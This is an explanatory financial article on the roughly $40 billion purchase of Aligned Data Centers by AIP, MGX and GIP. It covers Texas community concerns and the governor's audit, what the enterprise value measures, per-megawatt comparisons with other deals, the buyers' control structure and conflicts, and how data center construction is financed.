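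Water is a particular concern around Caprock, where farms depend on the Ogallala Aquifer. *Data center boom threatens Texas agriculture industry* (Lozano Carver, 2026) described farmers' worries about competing with data centers for water, land and electricity. Aligned's sealed cooling system should keep the campus's own water use low, but it won't reduce competition for land and electricity.

Fans and generators also make noise. In Frederick County, Aligned must submit a new noise analysis for county approval before each phase. When a resident asked which state agency monitored sound, the environment department said it had no role in enforcing noise rules and referred complaints to the sheriff's office.

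These worries have started to affect elections. On 3 November 2026, Harwood's voters rejected stricter reviews of large projects by 325 votes to 105. Greenwood called the town an outlier because voters elsewhere overwhelmingly supported measures to restrict or scrutinize data centers. To improve their standing, developers have put $340 million into rural community projects in Texas, according to *Data centers spend $340M to improve reputations in rural Texas* (Lozano Carver, 2026).

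### The Texas governor's conditions

Texas governor Greg Abbott once welcomed data centers enthusiastically. But on 10 June 2026 he told the state's Public Utility Commission to make them pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). He also promised legislation on efficient cooling, noise and distance from neighbors, and said he wanted to end the industry's tax break.

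The commission and ERCOT replied in July with a list of measures, some in force and others still in preparation. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026) includes a requirement that new data centers cut their power use quickly when ERCOT tells them to. Data centers would also have to help lower household bills, in addition to covering their own costs.

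On 3 August Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection through ERCOT. Each project must disclose:

- the tax breaks and other public money it receives or expects
- its annual and peak electricity use, and any power it will generate itself
- its water use, water sources and cooling technology
- its measures against noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors
- who owns and controls it

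ERCOT is to refuse a connection to any project that fails to comply.

Aligned issued a statement supporting Governor Abbott's directives and promised to fund the grid equipment its sites need, use no water for routine cooling, limit noise and light, and invest in local communities. These pledges match much of what Abbott asked for, but they contain no amounts of money, noise limits or deadlines that a resident could check. Aligned did not offer to give up tax breaks or help lower household bills. Supporting the audit let companies respond to public anger while committing to little. The Texas Tribune quoted Henson calling the audit and the industry's support for it a "political balancing act" during Abbott's campaign for reelection.

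The audit could cover any of Aligned's Dallas-area projects that are still waiting for an ERCOT connection. As worded, it does not cover Caprock, the company's largest announced Texas project, which will connect to the Southwest Power Pool. The order to make data centers pay for their infrastructure may still apply there, because the Public Utility Commission also regulates Xcel's rates in Texas. Abbott has also called for a ban on data centers in rural areas, as The Real Deal noted on the day the purchase of Aligned closed. Aligned, which already had a 313-acre rural campus under construction, did not address that proposal in its statement.

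## What the $40 billion measures

The buyers and sellers valued all of Aligned at about $40 billion, including planned sites that may still lack electricity or permits. That figure is an enterprise value, which counts debt, so the sellers almost certainly received less. Nobody appears to have published the amount they received.

### Enterprise value and the sellers' money

Enterprise value is the value of a business regardless of how its owners have financed it:

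*enterprise value = equity + debt − cash*

A company still has to repay its lenders after someone buys all of its equity, so its debt is part of what the business costs. Its cash reduces that cost, because the new owner can use it to repay some of the debt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Aligned owed $15 billion at closing and had $1 billion in the bank. The consortium would have paid Macquarie's funds and their co-investors $26 billion for the equity. If Aligned had owed $20 billion instead, the sellers would have received $21 billion, but the business would still have been worth $40 billion.

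Neither Aligned Data Centers' closing announcement nor the October 2025 announcements separate equity from debt. The MergerLinks deal database entry, *AIP, MGX, BlackRock, and GIP to acquire Aligned Data Centers* (2025), states that "financial terms were not disclosed". Aligned had no listed shares, so its equity value can't be worked out from a share price. Press reports often don't distinguish equity from debt. Dina (2026) wrote in *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal* that the consortium had taken over the company "for $40 billion", which readers would naturally take to be the amount paid.

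A smaller deal shows how much the two amounts can differ. In June 2026 Digital Realty, a large listed data center landlord, agreed to buy the investment firm Blackstone's 64% stake in three data centers in Northern Virginia. The companies gave the properties a gross value of $7.8 billion, and 64% of that is about $5 billion. Blackstone was to receive $3.5 billion, with $1.2 billion in cash and the rest in Digital Realty shares, according to Latham (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal. The $1.5 billion difference is presumably Blackstone's share of the properties' debt. It may also include construction costs, since Goodwin (2026), another law firm involved, described the ventures that own the buildings as still developing them.

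The buyer's own cash can be smaller still. In November 2026 a property company managed by Blackstone agreed to buy about three quarters of a group of Amazon data centers valued at $5 billion. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reported in *BXDC's $5 Billion AWS Deal Runs on $1.9 Billion of Cash* that new mortgages would fund half the value. That leaves $2.5 billion of equity, of which the buyer's share is $1.9 billion. The consortium may also have borrowed part of what it paid for Aligned, so even the equity price would not show how much of their own money the three buyers put in.

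The further $5 billion that the consortium committed for growth is separate from the $40 billion. The sellers receive none of this extra money, although Dina's article described the deal as having got "$5bn bigger". When an owner puts $5 billion into a company, its equity and cash both rise by $5 billion, so its enterprise value stays the same. Enterprise value changes only as the company spends the cash on buildings, and it rises by what those buildings are worth.

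It is not certain whether the $40 billion includes future construction spending. When Macquarie sold AirTrunk, an Asia-Pacific data center company, in 2024, both Macquarie (2024) and Blackstone (2024), which led the buyers, gave an enterprise value of more than A$24 billion. A footnote in each announcement said this included capital expenditure for committed projects, which is money AirTrunk had yet to spend on construction. The formula above leaves out such spending. The Aligned announcements have no such footnote, so the $40 billion probably excludes it. If the $40 billion did include, say, $10 billion of future construction, the sellers in the first example would have received $16 billion instead of $26 billion.

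### Price per megawatt

Analysts often compare data center deals by dividing the value by the capacity. In October 2025 Aligned reported more than 5 GW, so $40 billion was about $8 million per megawatt. By closing, nine months later, it reported more than 6.4 GW, which lowered the ratio by 22% to about $6.25 million, although the company's stated value had not changed.

The figure most likely stayed the same in both announcements because the parties agreed on the value in October. Such contracts commonly fix an enterprise value at signing, then adjust the payment at closing for changes in debt and cash. The Aligned contract isn't public, so it may have worked differently. Both announcements also say "approximately", so the value could have changed by several hundred million dollars and still been rounded to $40 billion.

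Even if the price had not been fixed, 1.4 GW of new plans might have added little to it. A company can enlarge a site plan cheaply, but its owner then has to pay for construction. CDC, a data center operator in Australia and New Zealand, is a useful comparison because its largest disclosed owner, the listed investment company Infratil, publishes an independent valuation of it every quarter. CDC's planned and operating capacity grew from 3.9 GW in June 2026 to 4.2 GW in September, according to Telecompaper's *CDC valuation broadly flat at AUD 18.45 bn*. Over the same three months, its equity valuation fell by A$78 million to A$18.45 billion. Infratil explained in its October announcement, *CDC Independent Valuation* (2026), that higher assumed interest costs had offset the progress in signing customers and adding sites.

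In the previous quarter, by contrast, CDC's equity value rose by A$3.5 billion, or 23.6%. Infratil's *CDC Independent Valuation* (2026), published in July, listed among the causes a 555 MW contract with one customer and a doubling of the capacity under construction. The planned total also grew, so comparing the two quarters can't isolate the effect of the contract or the construction. Still, a signed tenant is a much better reason to raise a valuation than a longer list of sites.

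The July valuation also shows how much the ratio depends on which megawatts are counted. CDC's equity of A$18,528 million and net debt (debt minus cash) of A$5,976 million add up to an enterprise value of A$24,504 million. It had 550 MW in operation, 810 MW under construction and another 2,580 MW that it intended to build by 2040. Dividing the enterprise value by all 3,940 MW gives A$6.2 million per megawatt. Excluding the megawatts it only intended to build gives A$18 million, and counting only those in operation gives about A$45 million.

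Only Aligned, its owners and its lenders can do the second and third of these calculations for the company, because it does not publish a breakdown of its 6.4 GW total. The price per running megawatt would have been $40 million if 1 GW had been running at closing, or about $13 million if 3 GW had been running.

The definition of a megawatt of capacity can also change. Until June, CDC reported "built" capacity, which included backup equipment and power losses. It then switched to the capacity that customers can lease. Its operating capacity in March was 680 MW on the old measure and 460 MW on the new one, so the switch alone would raise any price per operating megawatt by almost half. Aligned has not specified which measure it used for its 6.4 GW figure.

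The ratio also leaves out the cost of finishing the sites. Nelson's headline put the cost of DFW-04, the Plano building, at $700 million, or about $9.7 million for each of its 72 MW, although it is unclear whether that includes the tenant's share. A price of $6.25 million is a bargain for a running megawatt, but a buyer who pays that for a megawatt on a site plan might have to spend another $10 million before anyone can use it.

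### How a buyer might value the company

A buyer cares mainly about what the leases will earn. A simple version of the calculation is:

*value = (earnings per leased MW × leased MW × multiple) + value of sites not yet built*

Earnings here means rent minus the landlord's running costs, before interest, tax and depreciation (the gradual loss of a building's value). The multiple is the price divided by one year's earnings. Property investors often express this as a capitalization rate, or cap rate, which is the first year's net income divided by the price. A 4% cap rate is a multiple of 25, and a 7% cap rate is a multiple of about 14.

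If a leased megawatt earns $1.3 million a year and the buyer pays 25 times earnings, each leased megawatt is worth $32.5 million. Aligned would then need about 1.2 GW of leased capacity to be worth $40 billion if its other sites were worth nothing. The answer changes a great deal with these assumptions, so the table gives the leased capacity, in gigawatts, that would justify $40 billion under each pair.

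| Yearly earnings per leased MW | 15 times earnings | 20 times earnings | 25 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 million | 3.3 GW | 2.5 GW | 2.0 GW |
| $1.3 million | 2.1 GW | 1.5 GW | 1.2 GW |
| $1.8 million | 1.5 GW | 1.1 GW | 0.9 GW |

All three earnings figures have some support. The building in Loudoun County, Virginia, described earlier, collects a base rent of about $0.81 million per megawatt, and its tenant probably pays most of the running costs. The middle figure is close to CDC's. Infratil's *Interim results for the period ended 30 September 2026* (2026) reports that CDC has 1.1 GW of contracted capacity and forecasts that it will earn A$2.2 billion a year once fully deployed, or A$2 million per megawatt. That is about US$1.3 million at the exchange rate Macquarie used to convert AirTrunk's A$24 billion to US$16 billion. CDC's present earnings per megawatt are similar. It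 earned A$339 million in six months with 350 MW deployed, or about A$1.9 million per megawatt over a year.

The highest figure comes from the three data centers in Northern Virginia. Digital Realty (2026) expected a cap rate of over 6.5% on the $7.8 billion value once the buildings were fully in operation. That implies at least $507 million a year from 288 MW, or $1.76 million per megawatt. Where Aligned falls in this range depends on when its tenants signed their leases and which cities they are for, but it has not published its rents or earnings.

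The multiple is harder to choose. A cap rate of 6.5% corresponds to about 15 times earnings, and the 7% cap rate of Blackstone's Amazon purchase corresponds to about 14. A multiple of 25 looks very high by comparison, but growth might justify it. If a company earns $1 billion now and has signed leases that will raise its earnings to $2 billion, a price of $25 billion is 25 times its current earnings but only 12.5 times what it will soon earn.

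CDC shows how wide this gap can be. Its enterprise value in June was about 36 times its annualized earnings for the latest half-year, but about 11 times the earnings it expects from all its signed contracts. The calculation for Aligned uses leased megawatts, some of which may not be running yet, so a multiple based on current earnings would be too high.

#### Sites that are leased but unfinished

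The simple formula also treats every leased megawatt as already built. For an unfinished building, the buyer has to subtract the remaining construction cost. If a megawatt earns $1.3 million a year, is valued at 25 times earnings and costs $10 million to build, it is worth $22.5 million before construction starts, instead of $32.5 million. If half of Aligned's leased megawatts were still unbuilt, the company would need nearly 1.5 GW of leases to be worth $40 billion. It would actually need somewhat more, because rent that starts in two years is worth less than rent that starts today.

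CDC's figures allow a rough test of the method. Multiplying A$2.2 billion of contracted earnings by 25 gives A$55 billion. Operating sites can cover at most 550 MW of the 1.1 GW under contract, so CDC has to finish at least another 550 MW. Building that capacity at A$15 million per MW, the same cost as before at Macquarie's exchange rate, takes off A$8 billion. That leaves A$47 billion, nearly twice the independent valuation of A$24.5 billion. A multiple of 15 gives just under A$25 billion.

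The close match is partly luck. The contract figure is from September and the valuation from June, CDC had already spent some of the construction money, and the calculation assigns no value to CDC's later sites. But 15 is clearly a better multiple for CDC's contracts than 25. If the same multiple applies to Aligned, $40 billion would require about 2.1 GW of leased capacity if all of it were running, or nearly 2.8 GW if half were still unbuilt. Either would be a large share of 6.4 GW. The consortium may have counted on that much leased capacity, valued the remaining sites highly, or accepted a higher multiple than CDC's valuer did.

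#### Sites without a tenant

The last term in the formula is the value of sites that have no tenant and no building. If each unleased megawatt were worth $1 million, the leased capacity needed in the original example would fall from about 1.2 GW to 1.07 GW. At $2 million, it would fall to about 0.9 GW. These sites could therefore make up anywhere from a small part to more than a quarter of the $40 billion.

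Distant sites get a low value mainly because their income is so far off. CDC's valuer, which uses a multiple only as a cross-check, forecasts the cash that CDC's owners will receive each year until 2055 and discounts it, reducing each future amount to what an investor would pay for it now. In June it used a yearly rate of 12.45%, which blends the safe income from leased buildings with the risk in projects that have no customer. At that rate, a dollar due in ten years is worth 31 cents today, and a dollar due in 2040 is worth about 19 cents. A site that Aligned might open in the late 2030s would add very little to a price calculated this way, even though each of its megawatts counts as much in the 6.4 GW as one that is running now.

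### Comparison with other purchases

Buyers in other recent deals bought quite different things, as the values per megawatt suggest.

| Purchase | Stated value | Capacity | Value per MW | What the value covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, agreed 2025 | $40 billion | 5 GW at signing, 6.4 GW at closing | $8 million, then $6.25 million | A whole company, with running and planned sites |
| AirTrunk, agreed 2024 | $16 billion | 1.8 GW | $8.9 million | A whole company, plus committed construction spending |
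| Three Northern Virginia data centers, agreed June 2026 | $7.8 billion | 288 MW | $27 million | Fully leased buildings, some work remaining |
| Thirteen Amazon buildings, agreed November 2026 | $5 billion | 647 MW | $7.7 million | Finished shells that Amazon equips itself |

AirTrunk is the closest match to Aligned. Macquarie sold both, and both lease mainly to hyperscalers and had large expansion plans, but AirTrunk disclosed more. Customers had committed to more than 800 MW of its 1.8 GW, and it owned land for over 1 GW of further growth. Its price was about $20 million per committed megawatt, including construction. At that rate, $40 billion would buy about 2 GW of committed capacity, close to the result from CDC's multiple. If the $40 billion for Aligned excludes construction, the consortium would need more than 2 GW of commitments to get equal value.

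Macquarie and its partner, a Canadian pension fund, sold 88% of AirTrunk, and AirTrunk's founder sold part of his own stake. The A$24 billion is a valuation of the whole company, so here too the sellers received less than the headline figure.

The purchase of Switch in 2022 was more transparent. Two investment firms, DigitalBridge and IFM Investors, agreed to pay $34.25 a share for Switch, a landlord with campuses in Nevada, Michigan, Georgia and Texas, and put the total at about $11 billion including debt. Switch was publicly traded, so its shareholders had to know the price before they voted on it. Outsiders could see both the value of the business and what its owners would get, which they can't for Aligned.

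The Amazon deal's price of $7.7 million per megawatt is close to Aligned's only by coincidence. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust is buying 75% of two joint ventures, and Amazon's cloud business will keep the other 25% and rent all 13 buildings back. *Blackstone’s data centre trust buys 75% of 13 AWS buildings* (Dina, 2026) describes them as "powered shells", buildings with a power connection that the tenant fits out. The price therefore leaves out much of the electrical and cooling equipment that Aligned usually supplies. The capacity figure used to calculate it comes from *BXDC Q3 net income $15.6M; agrees $5.0B Amazon sale-leaseback* (secwatch.observer, 2026), an automated summary of the trust's filing with the securities regulator.

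Amazon will pay less rent for these shells than a tenant would for a fully equipped hall. A 7% cap rate on $5 billion is $350 million a year, or about $0.54 million per megawatt. In return, the trust gets unusually predictable income, because Amazon has signed for 12 years on triple-net terms, with rent rising 2.75% a year. Unlike Aligned's buyers, who are taking a great deal of construction risk, the trust is taking very little.

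The Northern Virginia buildings are at the other extreme, at $27 million per megawatt. They are fully leased and in the largest data center market in the United States. At that rate, Aligned's 6.4 GW would be worth about $173 billion. The $40 billion price equals the value of roughly 1.5 GW of such buildings.

### Whether it was the largest data center deal

The participants have described the size of the deal in different ways. In October 2025, Macquarie Asset Management claimed the deal was a record, with a footnote limiting the claim to enterprise value. Macquarie (2025) repeated the claim in its half-year report to shareholders that November, next to the $40 billion figure but without the footnote. When the deal closed in July 2026, the buyers and Aligned more cautiously called it "one of the largest private investments made to date in digital infrastructure".

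These statements can all be true, since digital infrastructure also includes fiber networks and cell towers. The buyers may have chosen a broader category in which they were less sure that the deal ranked first. Dina's July article returned to the stronger claim, calling the purchase the largest data center acquisition on record. That sentence links to a press release from Sterlington, the law firm that advised Aligned's management, so the record claim in the press probably also comes from a participant in the deal.

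Measured by enterprise value, the claim looks sound as of when Macquarie made it. Aligned's $40 billion was two and a half times AirTrunk's $16 billion, which Macquarie had also presented as a record, and more than three and a half times the value of Switch. The real gap with AirTrunk is probably wider, because AirTrunk's figure includes construction spending.

The equity price is not public, so it is unclear whether the sellers of Aligned received a record sum. The record covers only purchases of existing companies and buildings, so it excludes what cloud companies spend on building their own data centers, which can exceed $40 billion. A larger acquisition may have followed since July, although the Amazon deal in November was only an eighth the size of the Aligned purchase.

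## Who the buyers are and who controls the company

The buyers of Aligned were AIP, MGX and GIP, although many press reports named BlackRock, Nvidia, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Nvidia, Microsoft and xAI joined AIP, so any share they have in Aligned is indirect. BlackRock runs two of the three buyers and probably has the most influence over Aligned, although MGX may own the largest single stake. The buyers have not published the agreement that divides control among them.

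### The three buyers

On the day of the announcement, Newsio's *The Abu Dhabi investor that's funding AI while trying to save TikTok* (2025) described MGX as joining "investors including Nvidia, Microsoft, BlackRock and Elon Musk's xAI" in the purchase. Goldman's *BlackRock's $40 billion deal highlights the unstoppable AI data center gold rush* (2025) was more accurate, naming AIP as the party making the deal and Microsoft and Nvidia as companies that had helped form AIP.

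Aligned Data Centers listed the same three buyers at signing and at closing. Kirkland & Ellis (2025), which worked for the buyers, gives a matching account, and Skadden's *MGX and Consortium Close Acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026) also agrees, reporting that the firm advised MGX on buying Aligned "alongside" AIP and GIP. MGX probably wouldn't have needed its own lawyers for the purchase if it had only been a member of AIP.

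In October 2025 Aligned mentioned Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI only to explain what AIP was. In July 2026 it named no technology company, and wrote only that part of AIP's purpose was to "convene global technology leaders".

A company that invests in AIP owns part of AIP, which owns part of Aligned. If Nvidia supplied 5% of AIP's money and AIP bought 40% of Aligned (both numbers are invented), Nvidia would have an interest in 2% of Aligned and normally no vote on how to run it. It is more reasonable to call BlackRock a buyer, because it owns GIP and manages AIP, though much of the money belongs to its clients.

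### How AIP grew

BlackRock, GIP, Microsoft and MGX announced the partnership on 17 September 2024 under its original name, the Global AI Infrastructure Investment Partnership (BlackRock, 2024). It would invest mostly in the United States, and the rest in US partner countries.

Some of the founders already had ties to each other. According to Middle East AI News' *MGX-led consortium completes $40 billion Aligned buyout*, MGX had joined a GIP-led bid for AirTrunk, the Asia-Pacific company that Blackstone's group eventually bought. Microsoft had also invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that has two members on MGX's board.

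In March 2025 the partnership took its present name, and Nvidia and xAI joined. BlackRock (2025) announced that GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, and NextEra Energy, an American electricity company, would collaborate with the partnership. The Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA), Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, joined in June. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, had joined by October.

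| Organization | When it joined | Role |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock and GIP | September 2024 | Founders and managers |
| MGX | September 2024 | Founder and investor |
| Microsoft | September 2024 | Founder, promising both funding and expertise |
| Nvidia | March 2025, after advising from the start | Technical adviser, later also listed as a founder |
| xAI | March 2025 | Technology partner |
| GE Vernova and NextEra Energy | March 2025 | Energy collaborators |
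| Cisco | By June 2025 | Technology partner |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | June 2025 | Anchor investor |
| Temasek | By October 2025 | Anchor investor |

These roles involve different amounts of money and control. An anchor investor makes a large early commitment that helps a fund attract others. When the KIA joined, BlackRock (2025) called it the first non-founding anchor investor, so at least one founder had presumably made a large commitment already. A technical adviser can help design data centers without investing anything. The energy companies agreed to help AIP obtain power and equipment, and none of the announcements describes them as investors.

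#### Was Nvidia a founder?

Descriptions of Nvidia's role in the partnership (AIP) changed from one announcement to the next. At the 2024 launch, Nvidia was to "support" the partnership with its expertise. In March 2025 it joined as a member and remained technical adviser. In June, BlackRock listed four founders and called Nvidia a technology partner. But in October, Aligned listed Nvidia among the five companies that established AIP in September 2024.

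The October list conflicts with BlackRock's own account of the launch. The founders may have agreed later to give Nvidia equal status, or whoever drafted the announcement may have merged two lists. Neither BlackRock nor Aligned seems to have explained the change. In September 2026, 金融界's *传贝莱德(BLK.US)与IFM接近敲定250亿美元收购Stack亚太数据中心* (2026), a Chinese report based on unnamed sources, listed Nvidia among AIP's investors but gave no amount for its investment.

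#### What became of xAI

xAI is no longer an independent company. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it in February 2026, five months before the purchase of Aligned closed. It is unclear whether SpaceX took over xAI's place in AIP, or whether xAI had ever put money into it. The list of AIP's founders and investors in the Chinese report does not include either company.

### Who makes decisions in a fund

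A private investment fund usually has two kinds of partner. The general partner, which the fund manager normally controls, decides what to buy and when to sell. The limited partners supply most of the money and receive most of the profit, but they do not choose the investments. Large limited partners often sit on a committee that reviews conflicts of interest, and the fund's agreement may let them replace the manager in serious cases.

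BlackRock appears to run AIP from day to day, because its executives hold the top posts. Larry Fink is chairman of both companies. AIP's chief executive, Will Brilliant, is also GIP's global head of digital infrastructure, according to BlackRock (2026). MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, is AIP's vice chairman.

MGX's formal powers could be greater than that. When AIP launched, Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft and Abu Dhabi’s MGX to back $30bn BlackRock AI infrastructure fund* reported that GIP would run the fund but that Microsoft and MGX were general partners. If the article used the term in its legal sense, both companies would have a formal role in managing AIP. It may have meant only that they were major partners. AIP's partnership agreement would settle the question, but it does not appear to be public.

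#### Fund partners and co-investors

A partner in a fund gets a share of everything the fund buys, while a co-investor buys into one company and can examine it before committing. Co-investors often pay the manager lower fees and may get a board seat if their stake is large enough.

MGX is a founder of AIP and also a direct buyer of Aligned, so it can have an interest in Aligned both directly and through AIP. The KIA's infrastructure arm, Wren House, may also have invested in Aligned directly or negotiated special terms. The law firm Milbank advised Wren House in connection with the purchase (Milbank, 2026), and an investor in AIP would not usually need its own lawyers for one of AIP's acquisitions. Milbank did not give the size of any stake.

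GIP and AIP are separate buyers even though BlackRock manages both, most likely because they invest for different groups of clients. GIP's share may come from its fund GIP V, which had raised more than $25 billion by July 2025, but the buyers have not named the GIP fund or funds that took part.

### Who makes decisions at Aligned

A company's shareholders normally choose its board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive and approves the budget. When a few investors own a company together, they usually sign a shareholders' agreement that sets how many directors each owner may appoint and which decisions need a particular owner's consent. Those decisions commonly include selling the company, taking on large debts, issuing new shares and replacing the chief executive.

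An owner whose consent is required for a decision, such as a sale, can veto it but cannot force it. Owners with equal stakes can therefore have very different powers, and a small owner with several vetoes can have more influence than a larger one with none. The American government also considers vetoes when it judges whether a foreign investor controls a business.

Neither deal announcement lists Aligned's new directors, the number of board seats each buyer has or any vetoes. According to the closing announcement, Aligned will keep its "operational independence" under Andrew Schaap and his team. That presumably means the managers will continue to find sites, negotiate leases and build without asking the owners about every decision. The owners could still set the budget or, if enough of them agree, replace the managers.

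### BlackRock-led or MGX-led

News reports differ on who led the purchase. Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) described a group led by GIP, with MGX investing alongside it. Middle East AI News called the same group "MGX-led". The Information, a technology news site, also described MGX as leading the deal and reported that MGX would be Aligned's biggest shareholder. It attributed this to one person familiar with the sale.

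These reports can all be accurate, since one investor can organize a purchase while another contributes the most money. Suppose the consortium divided Aligned's shares like this:

- MGX: 40%
- AIP: 35%
- GIP's funds: 25%

MGX would be the largest shareholder, but BlackRock would manage 60% of the shares through AIP and GIP. BlackRock could outvote MGX on any question the owners decided by simple majority, unless MGX had a veto.

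MGX's financial interest could also be larger than its direct stake. If it had supplied a fifth of AIP's money, it would have an interest in another 7% of Aligned, for a total of 47%. AIP's managers would normally vote those extra shares, so MGX would get more of the profit but no more votes.

If MGX is the largest shareholder, as The Information's source says, and Aligned has only three shareholders, MGX must own more than a third. It could own more than half, in which case BlackRock would be the one that needed vetoes. If Wren House or other co-investors also hold shares directly, MGX could be the largest shareholder with less than a third.

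A news aggregator has also reported that MGX shares control of AIP with BlackRock, but this claim seems to come from the same article in The Information, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Being Aligned's largest shareholder would not in itself give MGX any control of AIP. Data Center Dynamics' description of MGX as a general partner and Al Idrissi's position as vice chairman are better evidence for the claim, but neither establishes that MGX has an equal say with BlackRock.

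"BlackRock-led" is therefore a fair description of who manages most of the buying group, provided that MGX does not hold a majority, though BlackRock may not have paid the most.

### Owners who are also customers

Al Idrissi described what each partner contributes in an interview with Essaid (2025), in *MGX, AIP and BlackRock’s GIP to acquire Aligned Data Centres*. He said that GIP has experience with infrastructure, BlackRock can raise capital on a large scale, and Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia bring "the technology expertise and the offtake". Offtake is a customer's commitment to use what a project produces, in this case computing capacity.

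He also said that all the hyperscalers were Aligned's customers and made up more than 80% of its business. He did not say whether he meant rent, megawatts or signed contracts. Taken literally, his statement means that Microsoft, which helped found one of Aligned's owners, also rents from Aligned.

This gives Microsoft conflicting interests. As a tenant it wants low rent, but as an investor in AIP it would gain a little from high rent. If Microsoft indirectly owned 2% of Aligned, it would get back at most $2 million of an extra $100 million in rent, so it would do much better by negotiating a cheap lease. AIP's other investors therefore have good reason to keep Microsoft out of decisions about its own leases.

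Competitors such as Amazon and Google would not want Microsoft to see their expansion plans, but a hyperscaler that plans a large lease has to tell the landlord where it wants to expand, how much power it needs and when. When BlackRock launched the partnership, it promised "full access on a non-exclusive basis" for a range of companies, so Microsoft should have no first claim on Aligned's space. Aligned's operational independence may also reassure Microsoft's competitors, although the announcements don't explain how Aligned will keep tenants' plans confidential from AIP's members.

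Nvidia could benefit in another way, because Aligned's tenants fill many of their halls with Nvidia's chips. Critics call some arrangements of this kind circular financing. MGX has a conflict too, because it also owns a minority stake in Vantage, another large data center landlord, according to The Information. Vantage and Aligned may well compete for the same tenants, sites and power. Al Idrissi listed both companies as parts of MGX's AI infrastructure portfolio.

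### AIP's money

AIP's first target is to raise $30 billion of equity, which could support up to $100 billion of investment once it adds $70 billion of debt. This borrowing would let AIP buy more than three times as much as it could with equity alone, but it would also magnify losses. If $100 billion of data centers lost 10% of their value, the lenders would still be owed $70 billion, and the owners' equity would shrink from $30 billion to $20 billion.

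By January 2026, AIP had raised about $12.5 billion, or about 42% of its equity target, which was still $30 billion in August 2026. On the January earnings call, Fink told analysts that BlackRock had not counted on AIP when it assessed GIP's value to the company, according to BlackRock's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

With the same proportion of debt, $12.5 billion would support about $42 billion of investment, slightly more than Aligned's value. Buying Aligned alone would therefore have used nearly all of AIP's money on its first purchase, and funds often limit how much they put into any one company so that a single failure can't ruin them. This may be one reason why MGX and GIP also bought shares directly.

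The partners have not disclosed how much each contributed to AIP. When Nvidia and xAI joined, BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI startup joins Microsoft-BlackRock US$30 billion AI fund* noted that the statement gave no details of members' commitments. The three buyers also have not disclosed how they divided the price of Aligned or the $5 billion they promised for growth. In October 2025 Al Idrissi suggested that the consortium's investment could lead to $5 billion to $10 billion of new equity over five years. The $5 billion committed at closing is at the bottom of that range, so the owners may add more.

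MGX has also started to raise money from outside investors, and by June 2026 it had collected close to $50 billion for an AI fund from investors in the Gulf and elsewhere. The announcements do not show whether MGX bought its share of Aligned with Abu Dhabi's money, outside investors' money or both.

### After Aligned

Aligned was AIP's first investment, and in September 2026 AIP was negotiating a second. Warner (2026) reported in *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* that AIP and IFM Investors, the Australian firm that helped buy Switch in 2022, were in exclusive talks to buy the Asia-Pacific data centers of Stack Infrastructure. Stack belongs to the American investment firm Blue Owl Capital and has sites in Japan, Australia and Malaysia.

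The people who described the talks to reporters expected a value of $20 billion to $25 billion. Blue Owl at first wanted more than $30 billion, according to 金融界. On 25 November, Bloomberg reported that the buyers were considering a lower offer because the data center industry had become more volatile, according to the Korean journalist 황's *블랙록, 스택 인프라 아·태 데이터센터 인수가 낮추나* (2026). As of early December, AIP does not appear to have signed an agreement for Stack.

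BlackRock has made other data center investments that may not involve AIP. In July 2026, a week after the Aligned purchase closed, BlackRock-managed funds agreed to take 80% of a 1 GW campus that Meta is building in El Paso, Texas. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, BlackRock partner on US$14 billion El Paso data centre* (2026) put BlackRock's cash contribution at about $4.9 billion but did not mention AIP. BlackRock manages many funds, so the El Paso campus should not count toward AIP's $30 billion without a statement that AIP took part.

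## How the company borrows to build

The $5 billion that the consortium committed at closing would pay for only a small part of what Aligned plans to build. At $10 million per megawatt, roughly the reported cost of DFW-04 in Plano, each gigawatt costs $10 billion. Aligned therefore borrows heavily, from different lenders at different stages of a building's life.

### Paying for one building

The owners' equity usually goes in first, when there is no rent and perhaps no tenant. It pays for land, design work and deposits to the electric utility. Once a customer has signed a lease, the company can get a development loan, which it draws in stages during construction. The lender charges for the risk that equipment or electricity arrives late. In June 2026, for example, the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a 150 MW expansion, according to Prior (2026), in *Applied Digital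 (NASDAQ: APLD) Raises $1.59B In Senior Secured Notes*.

Most of those risks are over once the building is finished and the tenant is paying rent. The owner can then replace the development loan with longer-term debt, often by securitization, which means selling bonds backed by the rent (Callahan, 2026, *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem*). The new debt is usually cheaper. It can also be larger than the loan it replaces, which gives the owner money for its next site.

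Suppose, with invented numbers, that a building costs $700 million and the owner pays for it with $210 million of equity and a $490 million loan. Once the tenant moves in, an appraiser values the building at $900 million. If long-term lenders will advance 70% of that value, the owner can borrow $630 million, repay the first loan and keep $140 million. The owner has then recovered two thirds of its equity and still owns the building, but owes $140 million more than before.

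DataBank, another American landlord, has done something similar. *DataBank Raises $1.1 Billion in Hyperscale Asset Securitization* describes how the company sold bonds to repay the loans that had financed three data centers and to fund new ones.

The lease largely determines how much a landlord can borrow, because lenders base the size of the loan on the contracted rent, as Clifford Chance points out. The building in Loudoun County, Virginia, described earlier, brings in about $65.1 million a year in rent. If a lender required the rent to be at least 1.5 times the interest, the owner could pay up to $43.4 million a year in interest. That would support about $723 million of debt at 6% interest, or $620 million at 7%.

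### Aligned's development loans

At the start of 2025, Aligned raised about $12 billion. Bloomberg Law's *BlackRock’s Big Data-Center Buy Is a Lesser-Known Firm* (2025) compared this favorably with what some leading AI startups could raise in a single round. Commercial Property Executive's *Aligned Taps $2.6B Credit Facility for Data Center Expansion* divides the sum into more than $5 billion of primary equity and more than $7 billion of debt commitments. Primary equity is money that investors pay the company for new shares. A debt commitment is a lender's promise to lend, and the company owes only fees on it until it draws the money.

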